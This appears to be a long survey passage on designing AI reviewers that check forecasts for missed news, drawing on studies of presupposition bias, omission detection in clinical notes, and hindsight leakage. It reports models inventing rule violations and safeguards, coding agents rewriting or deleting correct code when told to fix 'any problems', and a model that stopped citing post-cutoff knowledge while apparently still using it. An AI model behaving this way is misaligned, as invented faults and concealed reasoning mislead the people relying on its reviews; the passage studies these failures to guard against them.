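GLM-5.1 still noticed the repeated squares when given the neutral instruction, but it no longer claimed that anyone had broken a rule. It suggested adding notes to the board so the player could track earlier moves. In a missed-news check, the equivalent would be suggesting a topic to watch in future without blaming the forecast error on it.

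The original prompt already let the models add nothing "when the failures do not warrant any", but that wording still implies that there were failures. So the option to add nothing wasn't enough on its own to stop GLM-5.1.

### Loops that only add fixes

The researchers then ran the models in a four-round loop, in which the system permanently kept any added safeguard that didn't lower the score. They removed the mention of failing games from the instruction and told the models in each round's prompt that all twelve games were free of failures.

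The false fix still came back, appearing in 1 of 60 loops after the first round and in 8, 10 and 11 after the next three. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had never added it in a single review, did so in 5 of its 12 loops. The researchers attribute this to the model's role in the loop, which was to propose additions. Once the fix was added, it couldn't be removed, and keeping it didn't lower the score because it had no effect on the games.

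Accepting only changes that improved the score helped, but in records that also contained real failures, the false fix still got in alongside useful ones in 2 of 60 loops. The best method required the model to cite a game in which the safeguard would have prevented a failure, and a program checked the citation. This kept the false fix out and let the real fixes in across all 60 loops.

A loop that can delete rules may still keep harmful ones if a model judges its own rules. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write themselves lessons while doing tasks in apps, shops and simulated homes. One system, ACE, never removes a lesson. In the worst case, its lessons lowered an agent's score by 69.6 points compared with having none.

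One harmful lesson was to always give a "non-empty" answer when finishing a task, although many tasks required no answer. With lessons like this in its prompt, the agent gave an unwanted answer in 69.0% of those tasks, up from 37.5%. The model that judged the lessons marked this one as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It received only attempts that used the lesson, so it couldn't compare them with attempts that didn't.

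Pham and colleagues solved this by switching groups of related lessons on and off at random in practice tasks and comparing the success rates. Average success was 66.9 with the lessons chosen this way, 55.5 with all the lessons, 54.1 with none and 53.8 when the agent chose the lessons itself. The same method could work for news-selection rules, and testing several groups of rules at once would take fewer forecasts than removing one group at a time.

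### From board games to news

*Phantom Guardrails* didn't test forecasting, so applying its findings to missed news is an inference. The three conditions do seem easy to meet in that setting, and the first may be met almost every time, since a language model can nearly always find a plausible story.

The list of possible influences on a forecast is also open-ended, so nobody can truthfully add a note saying that a price depends on ten particular things and nothing else. A system could ask the reviewer to flag only certain kinds of news and put other ideas on a separate list. For electricity demand, the flagged kinds might include power-station failures and factory closures. This would probably reduce invented explanations, but it could hide an unusual event that mattered.

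The instruction is the easiest condition to change. The question in the 2024 reviewer's prompt is whether any news was missed, which is less loaded than "failing games", but the answer form is written for a missed item. Wang and colleagues allowed for an empty answer in the same system's prompt for selecting news, which includes "if there is no suitable news, please say no", but not in the review prompt. In the prompt that follows the review, they ask for "several" new rules based on the missed news. In the printed example, one article about the Brisbane lockdown led to at least five rules.

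False flags could be more common in forecast review than in the board game, because a bad forecast contains a real error and so gives the reviewer something to explain even under a neutral prompt. A false rule about news can also do more damage than the board game's false safeguard, which did nothing, because the rule changes what the forecaster reads. That change also gives a re-forecast test a chance of detecting the false rule.

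Code review provides more evidence that models asked to look for problems tend to act as if they found some. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) asked coding agents to review each of five correct sets of changes and fix "any problems". In 25 runs per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code 64% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so every time. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% of runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%.

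In 75 runs, the agents were instead told to fix whatever an external checker had found. It had found nothing, and they made no edits. This comparison changes the task as well as the information, and Wynter's company sells the checker. The high rates without the checker are still striking, especially because the instruction mentioned only "any problems" and two of the models were recent.

### Wording the question

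Stronger presuppositions probably make false reports more likely. *Phantom Guardrails* only compared prompts with and without a presupposition, but *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested five strengths on questions about health, science and general knowledge. Overall, models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. With the strongest wording, which demanded an article with evidence for the claim, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. "List the news the forecaster missed" is therefore probably riskier than "Was any news missed?"

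The prompt also shouldn't ask for a fixed number of items. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find language errors in short passages. When the prompt overstated the number of errors by two, the four GPT and Claude models reported exactly that number in 93% to 100% of cases. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one without being told a number. When told there were six, it reported the same one and made up five more. The two Gemini models barely responded to the number, and stating only that a text had errors made little difference to any model.

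Asking for an explanation can have a similar effect. In Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether short programs met their requirements. On one set of tasks, it rejected 36% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 88% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. Across all the models, about 14% of the explanations for rejecting correct code relied on a requirement the model had invented, much like GLM-5.1's rule about repeated squares. The longer prompt affected Gemini 2.0 Flash much less than GPT-4o.

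These results suggest asking for the verdict first and the details later. The first prompt might read:

> Below are a forecast, the information the forecaster received and the other news available before the cut-off time. Did the forecaster lack any news item that should have changed the forecast? Answer "yes", "nothing was missed" or "cannot tell". A forecast can be badly wrong even when nothing was missed.

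The reviewer would get a second prompt only if it answered "yes". That prompt would ask for the article, its publication time and the relevant passage. A program can check that the article exists, that it was published early enough and that the forecaster didn't receive it. Unlike the program in the board game, it can't check whether the article should have changed the forecast. The wording of the prompts also needs testing, including on control cases where the forecaster missed nothing.

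### What a "nothing was missed" answer can hide

A reviewer given the option to answer "nothing was missed" may choose it when something was. In Jin and Chen's results, the longer prompt made GPT-4o reject far more correct programs, but it also cut the share of faulty programs accepted from about 4% to almost zero. A prompt that makes it easier to report no fault could have the opposite effect and let more real faults through.

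In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. The three fairly small models they tested chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. A random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect as "Unknown".

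When the models answered the skipped questions again without the "Unknown" option, they got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so they probably worked out about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. Many of the "Unknown" answers were therefore reasonable, but in a substantial minority of cases the model could have worked out the answer. The option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so it is hard to predict how much it would affect missed-news checks, if at all.

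In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods for making models challenge false assumptions in questions. They found that the methods that did this best also tended to reject more true assumptions. Only about 13% of a sample of 100 real user questions contained a false assumption, and at that rate, simply answering the question worked best overall. Similarly, a reviewer encouraged to consider luck could attribute too many errors to it and overlook news that the forecaster did miss.

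Whether the option is worthwhile depends on how common omissions are. Take the earlier invented reviewer, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, and suppose that adding "nothing was missed" lowers these to 60% and 5%:

| Forecasts with an omission, out of 1,000 | Real omissions no longer found | False flags avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 225 |
| 500 | 100 | 125 |

In the first row, the option helps unless overlooking an omission is more than about 11 times as bad as raising a false flag. In the second, it does harm if overlooking an omission is even 1.3 times as bad. The option is therefore more useful when flags go straight into permanent rules than when an analyst checks each one.

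One way to limit the losses is to randomly sample the "nothing was missed" answers and ask the reviewer for its best candidate in each case. Because this prompt again demands an answer, most candidates will probably be weak. They should go to a re-forecast test, not into the rules. If articles of the same type repeatedly improve other forecasts, the reviewer is probably choosing "nothing was missed" too readily.

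## Omitted facts in clinical notes: how well models detect what is absent

A reviewer could also answer "nothing was missed" because it is bad at detecting omissions. The best evidence on this comes from tests outside forecasting, which use medical notes and text with deleted lines.

### Deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could list the lines missing from a document, given the original and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. Models were scored on F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. A perfect score is 100. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. A simple program could have done the task by comparing the two versions.

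Three of the models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. They scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on software changes when searching for inserted lines from Harry Potter. When lines were deleted instead, they scored between 30 and 74 on poems and between 29 and 36 on software changes.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the rest. The model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one, which leaves no text in the copy. When the researchers put the words "missing line" at each gap, scores rose by an average of 41.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, for example, rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where each gap is, which would help whatever the cause.

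Newer models have nearly solved the easier parts of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making AI evaluations reproducible, reran it with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored about 99 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On software changes, the model scored 44.7 when the prompt specified which kind of line to look for and 23.4 when the prompt was more general.

Even recent models overlook what is missing from pictures. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on images with an essential part edited out. The models correctly reported the part as not visible in 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 97.6% for people.

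### Building notes with one known omission

Comparing texts line by line is a poor stand-in for a missed-news check, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on facts missing from clinical notes. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, and a second model may then check the note against the transcript. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

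To score the reviewers, the researchers needed notes with known omissions. Public collections pair transcripts with notes written by clinicians, but those notes have too many errors to serve as the answer key. When Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of them with their transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Most often the note lacked a fact, but some notes also turned a doctor's guess into a definite diagnosis. These counts may be too high, because the model applied a strict standard and one collection's notes are brief by design, but even several errors per note would make the notes useless for testing whether a reviewer can find one missing fact.

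They built their own answer key from the transcripts instead:

1. A model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and quotes the words that support each fact.
2. Three more model calls check the list for unsupported facts, poor judgements of importance and information from outside the transcript.
3. A model corrects the clinician's note against the list, which produces the "clean" note.
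4. A model finds every place where the clean note states a chosen fact, and a model from another family checks the result.
5. The system deletes the fact everywhere, or deletes only the main statement of it.
6. Models from two families check the edited note.

The method of listing facts seems reliable. On 27 consultations that the researchers wrote themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists.

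Deleting a fact completely was difficult, and 55 of 126 attempts (44%) failed the final check. In 29 of the failures the fact was still somewhere in the note, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally. Others had lost a second fact or text that didn't state the target fact, and some failed in more than one way. Clinical notes are repetitive, and 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Some targets also combined several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical and medical history, so the failure rate would probably be lower for single facts.

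Fox and colleagues discarded the failures and used 293 notes with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact, each paired with its clean version. Many of the notes with omissions still contained some trace of the missing fact. One weakness is that the notes with added or altered facts all came from an earlier round of construction. But the gap between the two kinds of error widened slightly when the researchers counted only the newly built omissions.

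### Asking whether anything is missing

The eight reviewer designs combined three choices. The reviewer either checked only whether the transcript supported the note or also checked whether the note was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It reviewed each note either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

The main measure is how often the reviewer rated the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

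In practice, a reviewer sees one note and has no clean version to compare it with. The best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no designs that checked completeness flagged about 40% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean ones.

Rewording the prompt did little to fix this. Deleting the line "omissions are NOT errors" from one of the researchers' existing prompts didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the reviewer flagged 12.1% of clean notes with or without the instruction. Asking eight times instead of once improved the comparison between paired notes by only about 0.04 on average. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, produced gains that disappeared on new notes.

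To keep costs down, these reviewers had to answer without reasoning first, so their scores understate what a current model can do. When allowed to reason, one of them improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions. A Gemini model, which always reasons, caught about 20% of omissions while flagging between 1% and 4% of clean notes. Both were still much better at finding added or altered facts, so that gap is a more reliable finding than the near-chance scores on omissions.

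Doctors, unlike the models, seem to catch omissions about as often as false statements. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors of each kind.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Detection improved when the reviewing model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, instead of answering one open question about the whole note, such as "Is anything missing?" A question like "Does the note record the patient's penicillin allergy?" gives the model a specific fact to search for.

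Fox and colleagues tested two versions. The *pipeline* uses separate model calls to list the facts, grade their importance and check each one, and it flags the note if any critical fact is absent. With the *single prompt*, one model lists and checks the facts, then scores the note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. GEPA had generated this prompt during an early search, but the prompt worked only once the model had room to reason.

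| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best scored design, one open question | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about 5 cents a note, against 45 cents for the pipeline. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms, and its flags identify the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a number. The better choice depends partly on how common omissions are. If 10% of notes had an omission, about 50% of the pipeline's flags would fall on those notes, compared with 40% for the single prompt. If half of the notes had one, the figures would be 90% and 86%, and the single prompt's higher detection rate would be a stronger reason to choose it. These are rough estimates, since the false-alarm rates come from only 3 pipeline flags and 7 single-prompt flags on 112 clean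 notes.

The list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave a reviewer the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, the reviewer's result on paired notes rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate present-or-absent verdict for each fact, it reached 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes the average. On one set of notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, compared with 7.6% for a cut-off on the average at the same false-alarm rate.

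Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline and work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools. The pipeline also resembles the way they built the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. A cruder method with different prompts and its own list of facts did about as well on paired notes, so that advantage probably doesn't fully explain the pipeline's results.

The original cut-offs for both methods clearly didn't carry over to 261 notes from real AI scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified error, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the notes with no verified error probably had omissions that nobody had verified, which may explain some of those flags. With a new cut-off, the single prompt caught 32.2% of omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. Anyone using this approach on news would also have to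 set a new cut-off.

### Facts that survive elsewhere

Both methods almost completely failed on notes that omitted the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged 4 (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

If a fact omitted from one section of a note still appears in another, one could argue that nothing is missing. Fox and colleagues reply that the remaining statement was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might not look. For example, an examination finding might be absent from the examination section but appear in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. This is a fair complaint about a medical record, but it concerns the note's organisation more than its content.

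A reviewer looking for missed news would be right not to flag an article that only repeats the input, since the forecaster has missed nothing material. The harder case is an article that adds one important detail to a story the forecaster has already seen. For example, the input might mention that bushfires have damaged infrastructure, while an unseen article reports that the main transmission line to a city has failed. A reviewer could easily decide that the input already covers this. In the closest clinical cases, only a fragment of the fact remained in the note, and the single prompt caught 27.9% of these omissions, compared with 53.3% when the fact was completely gone.

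Repetition would also be a problem for anyone who tests a reviewer by withholding news, because removing one report of a factory closure does little to hide the closure if three other reports remain.

### Agreeing on what matters

A reviewer that finds an absent fact still has to decide whether it matters, and models often disagree about this. Fox and colleagues had two models from the same family grade 171 potential errors as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance, especially if both used "critical" a lot. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

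κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model uses each grade. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was only 0.177 in this case, which implies the models would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance.

The researchers then wrote a rubric. An error is critical if the next clinician might act differently because of it, or if it creates a safety risk. It is supporting if it only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. Borderline errors get the lower grade. With this rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 items. Comparing this kappa with the earlier one somewhat exaggerates the rubric's effect, because the models and most of the items were different. Repeating the original comparison with the rubric gave a kappa between 0.50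 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

Models can agree and still be wrong. A doctor on the research team regraded ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical, and at first judged only one to be critical. After seeing more context, the doctor judged six to be critical and all ten to be clinically important to some degree.

Doctors' past choices about what to include in summaries may be a better guide to importance than a language model's judgment. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used records from 5,000 hospital admissions to train and test a small model that predicts which sentences doctors would include in a summary. For a new patient, the small model picks the 100 sentences it ranks highest, and a language model checks which of them an AI-written summary doesn't cover. Two doctors reviewed 250 of the flagged sentences. At least one doctor confirmed 56.4% of them as meaningful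 omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When GPT-5-mini judged importance instead, these figures were 33.2% and 6.8%.

Lin and colleagues measured only the precision of the flags, because finding the omissions that both methods missed would have required the doctors to read every record in full. The doctors also disagreed about half of the flags that either of them confirmed, so even expert judgments are an uncertain standard for checking the flags.

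In forecasting, error reductions show which news mattered, and Liu and colleagues used them to train their ranking model. Training on the articles people had previously chosen would be less useful, because the model would also learn those people's blind spots.

### Checking news one fact at a time

A missed-news check has an advantage over the clinical one, because a program can list the articles the forecaster didn't receive. This list serves roughly the same purpose as the gap markers in Fu and colleagues' test. The reviewer must then judge whether the forecaster's input already contained an article's content and whether that content mattered.

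The second model should probably judge one article at a time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest Qwen2.5 model had an F1 score of 77 when it judged each word separately, but only 48 when it had to list all the words that fitted. Letting a model reason first can close this gap. GPT-5.1 almost eliminated it, but that task had a simple rule, and no simple rule determines which news affects a currency.

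Chen and colleagues also had models review answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. The models caught wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check a listed answer directly, but it has to think of a missing one itself. Giving the reviewer a list of articles the forecaster didn't see removes that difficulty, provided someone collected the article that mattered.

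The checks for the earlier forecast of Sunday's electricity demand in New South Wales might look like this. The smelter and transmission-line articles are invented.

| Fact in an unseen article | Does the input contain it? | Does it matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday will be warm | Yes, as a forecast high of 28°C | Yes | No flag |
| A large smelter will shut for the weekend | No | Yes | Flag |
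| A transmission line to a city has failed | Only partly, as damaged infrastructure | Yes | Flag the new detail |
| A government has ruled on a Netflix film | No | No | No flag |

Each "yes" in the second column should come with a quotation from the input, so that a person or a program can check it. A written rubric would help with the third column. For electricity, it might count a fact as important if it would lead a competent forecaster to change the day's demand forecast by at least 1%. This is like the clinical question of whether the next clinician would act differently, but it is easier to answer because a re-forecast test shows how much the fact changes the forecast.

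False flags are harder to avoid with news than with clinical notes, because the reviewer has to pass over many more unimportant items. A consultation produced about 38 facts, and a good note should contain most of them. Wang and colleagues' pool had more than a hundred articles a day, and a good forecast could ignore nearly all of them. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of unimportant articles, independently of each other, then with 100 such articles it would raise at least one false flag on 63% of forecasts. To keep that figure at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one unimportant article in 2,000.

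Fox and colleagues tried a cruder method without a strict test of importance. It checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged the note if any of them was not fully covered. It caught 99% of the omissions, but it also flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

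## Information from after the forecast: article dates and the reviewer's memory

A reviewer's list of unseen articles should include only news that the forecaster could have read. Later information can get into the check if the list includes an article published or edited after the cut-off time, or if the reviewer learned what happened from its training data.

Deleting the outcome from the prompt reduces hindsight bias, but a late article can still report the result, and the model's training data can contain it. Both problems could have affected the 2024 news system, because its pool included articles from the day it was predicting, and GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran into 2023, the last year of the system's news.

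Filtering out text that reveals the outcome isn't reliable either. When Zhu and colleagues used a model to discard patient summaries that revealed the diagnosis, 46.9% of the remaining summaries still contained a word from the diagnosis.

### Three times to compare

The earlier New South Wales forecast for Sunday 10 November 2019 used demand data for all of Saturday, so this example assumes the forecaster made it at midnight. The example also includes an invented smelter.

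| What happened | Sydney time |
|---|---|
| A large smelter breaks down | Saturday, 9 p.m. |
| The forecaster predicts Sunday's demand | Midnight |
| A newspaper reports the breakdown | Sunday, 6 a.m. |

The breakdown came before the forecast, but the article is inadmissible because it was not available until six hours after the cut-off. A reviewer that checks only whether the event came before the forecast will wrongly accept the article. If the smelter's operator had posted a notice at 10 p.m., the notice could be a material omission, and the reviewer should flag that instead of the article.

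Calendar dates are not precise enough for this check. Sydney was 11 hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) that weekend, so the article appeared at 7 p.m. on Saturday in UTC. A filter that accepts every article published on Saturday in UTC would include it.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter of this kind with an archive of 18.8 million news articles, built for replaying old questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The coarse filter probably does little harm there, because the paper schedules no forecasts in the last two days before a question closes. A day-ahead electricity forecast is made too close to the outcome to allow a two-day gap.

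The dates are also uncertain. In the same archive, 58.6% of articles carry a publication date from the web page's data, 28.3% a modification date and 13.1% the time when a crawler copied the page. A newspaper may add Sunday's news to a Saturday article without updating its date, so later news appears under an earlier date. A modification date can also make an article look too recent. If an editor fixes a typo in a Saturday article on Monday, the article may be dated Monday, and the check will exclude news that the forecaster could have read.

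The copying time is the safest of the three, since the saved text can't be newer than the copy. Ye and colleagues also had a language model screen retrieved articles for signs of the outcome, which should catch blatant edits. Anyone running a live forecaster can avoid most of this problem by saving the articles when it makes the forecast.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A date filter does nothing about the reviewer's memory. The obvious remedy is to tell the reviewer to use only information from before the cut-off, and Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, tested how well models obey. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who built the news-reading system.) They used four tasks:

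| Task | What the model had to do | What counted as a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | Predict the share price of one of seven large US technology companies a year ahead | A prediction within 3% of the actual price |
| Event dates | Give the exact date of an unpredictable event after the cut-off | The correct date |
| Wikipedia facts | List facts about a topic from before the cut-off | A fact in the latest version of the page but not in the version from around the cut-off |
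| Research papers | Name notable papers published before the cut-off | A paper that first appeared on or after the cut-off |

For stock prices and event dates, the researchers first asked the model for the answer without any cut-off and kept only the cases it answered correctly, because a model can't leak information it never learned.

The next table shows leakage rates for three models from 2024. The first figure in each cell is for a prompt that only set the date, such as "assume today is" followed by the cut-off. The second is for a prompt that also banned later information. The third is for having the model check its first answer for leaks and redo it if necessary.

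| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 87%, 7%, 5% | 87%, 44%, 26% | 36%, 6%, 7% |
| Event a week after the cut-off | 67%, 38%, 34% | 60%, 27%, 3% | 97%, 98%, 20% |
| Event a year after the cut-off | 12%, 4%, 4% | 28%, 2%, 4% | 86%, 72%, 4% |
| Wikipedia facts | 13%, 10%, 13% | 20%, 21%, 23% | 14%, 14%, 15% |
| Research papers | 82%, 86%, 81% | 66%, 81%, 40% | 78%, 77%, 39% |

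The prohibition often helped with stock prices and event dates, but it made almost no difference to Wikipedia facts and didn't help with research papers. The large drop in leaks for GPT-4o on stock prices overstates the improvement, because even a wild guess counts as free of leaks. With the prohibition, GPT-4o's predictions were on average 491 dollars away from those of human analysts, compared with 72 dollars without it.

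Leakage was usually worst when the event came only a week after the cut-off. This is a problem for missed-news checks, which often examine forecasts made a day or a week before the event.

Naming papers from before a certain date is the task most like recalling which news was available. A model may describe a paper's contents accurately but be imprecise about the month it appeared. The percentages probably overstate the problem a little, because a whole list of five or six papers seems to count as leaked if one was too recent. Still, a program can look up dates, so a reviewer shouldn't have to judge them from memory.

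People get dates wrong too. The ExAnte paper includes a sample question about when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, with the date set to 28 January 2012. The ship ran aground on 13 January, so the correct answer wouldn't leak information from after the set date.

The wording of the instruction makes some difference. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found less leakage with "Use only information available before" a date than with "Assume today is" that date, and less when the instruction came before the question than after it. But newer, more capable models still leaked, which the researchers attribute to the models' better memory of later events. Training two small Qwen models to judge whether an answer used later knowledge worked much better, cutting leakage by about 42 and 38 percentage points. A model trained this way might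 help screen flags, though nobody seems to have tried that.

### Testing a model's memory from outside

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured the influence of memory in 15 models, including several from 2026, without access to their internals or training data. Each model received US economic data for one month, exactly as published at the time, and had to write eight hypotheses about the market's direction. The data covered 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026. Jia varied only the information about the date:

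- The full version gave the date and other details that could identify the period.
- The date-only version gave the date but removed those details.
- The masked version removed both.
- The false-date version labelled the data with a date 66 months away from the true one.

For each version, Jia calculated how often the model predicted a fall in 11 crisis months, such as those of the 2008 financial crisis, and subtracted how often it did so in 36 calm months. The effect of the date is

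(crisis − calm, date only) − (crisis − calm, masked)

The economic data are the same in both versions, so a positive effect means the date itself made the model's answers about crisis months more pessimistic. The effect was 21.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 32.6 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 41.6 for DeepSeek v4-flash. It was clearly above zero in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it.

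False dates had a similar effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 became pessimistic when data from another time was labeled with a crisis month. The gap between its answers for crisis and calm months was 49.5 points larger when Jia grouped the answers by false date than by true date.

This can happen even if the model hasn't memorized the exact outcome. A reviewer of the New South Wales forecast is unlikely to have memorized Sunday's demand in megawatts, but its training data probably included reports that that season's bushfires became a national disaster. It may therefore give an early article about the fires more weight than a reader would have given it on that Saturday.

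Removing the date from the prompt does not reliably hide it, because some models can work it out. Given economic figures with the dates masked, GPT-5.5 named the correct year for every month before its training data ended, Claude Sonnet 5 for 95% of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for only 20%. News articles would probably be much easier to date, since they name politicians, companies and disasters.

It is safer to review events that happened after the model's training data ended. To find that point, Jia gave each model only a date and asked 20 times what the market did next. In the 12 models with usable results, recall collapsed at dates ranging from December 2023 to October 2025. Developers gave official cut-off dates for seven of these models. Recall ended three to eight months before the official date in five cases, on that date in one, and a month after it in the last. The official date is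 therefore a fairly cautious guide, but adding a margin of a few months would be sensible.

Choosing a reviewer is awkward because a newer model may reason better about evidence, but its training data also covers more outcomes. Ye and colleagues started their evaluation period in March 2026, after the reported cut-off or release of all 12 models they tested. A model trained on data from late 2026 would have many of the answers in its training data. Remembered outcomes are less of a problem for systems that review their forecasts soon after the outcome than for researchers reusing electricity data from 2019.

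Jia's design could also test a missed-news reviewer. The reviewer would receive the same forecasts and articles with true dates, no dates and false dates, and the tester would compare its flags. Some differences would be legitimate, since a heatwave warning in Sydney means more in January than in July. Shifting the dates by whole years keeps the season the same, which is why Jia ran a version with a 72-month shift. The test should use the reviewer exactly as deployed, including its numerical precision, because the date effect for one Qwen model was 19.3 points at one precision and 5.6 at another.

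### Screening the reasons for a flag

If every suitable reviewer might know the outcome, one can at least look for later knowledge in its reasons. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, developed a way to do this for written forecasts:

1. A language model splits the explanation into separate claims. Statements of the outcome or its consequences always count as leaked, while definitions and general background never do.
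2. For events, measurements and publications, the system searches for the date when each claim became public knowledge. For example, the basketball player Kevin Durant's scoring average for the 2018–19 season became knowable only in April 2019, when the season's statistics were final.
3. The system estimates each claim's influence by adding the claims in many random orders and averaging how much the prediction changes when that claim is added. This average is called a Shapley value.

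The final score is the share of total influence that comes from leaked claims:

Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a reviewer flags the smelter operator's notice from 10 p.m. on Saturday and gives three reasons. The smelter uses a lot of power (influence 0.2), the notice reported a fault (0.3), and the shutdown lasted until Tuesday (0.5). Nobody knew on Saturday how long the shutdown would last, so the score is 0.5 / 1.0, or 50%. A fresh session could rate the notice again using only the other two reasons. If it still rates the notice as important, the flag is more credible.

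Zhang and colleagues tested the method on predictions by Claude Sonnet 4 about US Supreme Court cases, basketball salaries and share returns. They also built a system that checks the claims, searches again if any are leaked and bases the final prediction only on verified ones. Court predictions contained almost no leaked claims under any method. The other results were:

| Measure | No time limit | Told the cut-off | Claims checked |
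|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage score, salaries | 24.0% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Leakage score, shares | 17.1% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of share rankings (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

In the share test, the model had to rank companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, which depended heavily on the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling the model the cut-off date removed most of the leaked claims from its explanations but barely changed its accuracy. It most likely still used what it knew about the pandemic but stopped mentioning it.

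A reviewer could do the same by choosing an article from memory and then giving reasons that were all public before the cut-off. The screen can therefore catch a bad flag, but a flag that passes may still depend on hindsight. Weighting the claims added little in these tests. A simple count of leaked claims gave 23.0% for salaries and 17.1% for shares without a time limit, so a missed-news check could probably start with the simple count.

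### Published and findable

An article can be public before the cut-off even though the forecaster has little chance of finding it. In Forecast-Dojo, a search returns five articles unless the forecaster asks for more, and the forecaster can open only articles that its searches have returned. If a relevant article ranks fortieth for every sensible query, the search tool is the main reason the forecaster missed it. The article may still be a material omission, but telling the forecaster to pay more attention to the article's subject won't help if the tool never returns it.

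One can test whether a forecaster could have found an article by rerunning the search as it worked at the cut-off. The person or model writing the queries must not know the outcome. "Smelter breakdown" is an obvious search on Monday, but on Saturday night a forecaster would more likely have tried "New South Wales electricity demand".

A fair check needs records that most forecasting systems don't keep by default:

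| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| A copy of each article, with the time of copying | Whether this version of the text existed before the cut-off |
| Every search and its results | Whether the forecaster could find the article |
| The complete input, including every page opened | Whether the forecaster already had the information |
| The reasoning and the forecast, with their times | Whether the forecaster considered the information and rejected it |

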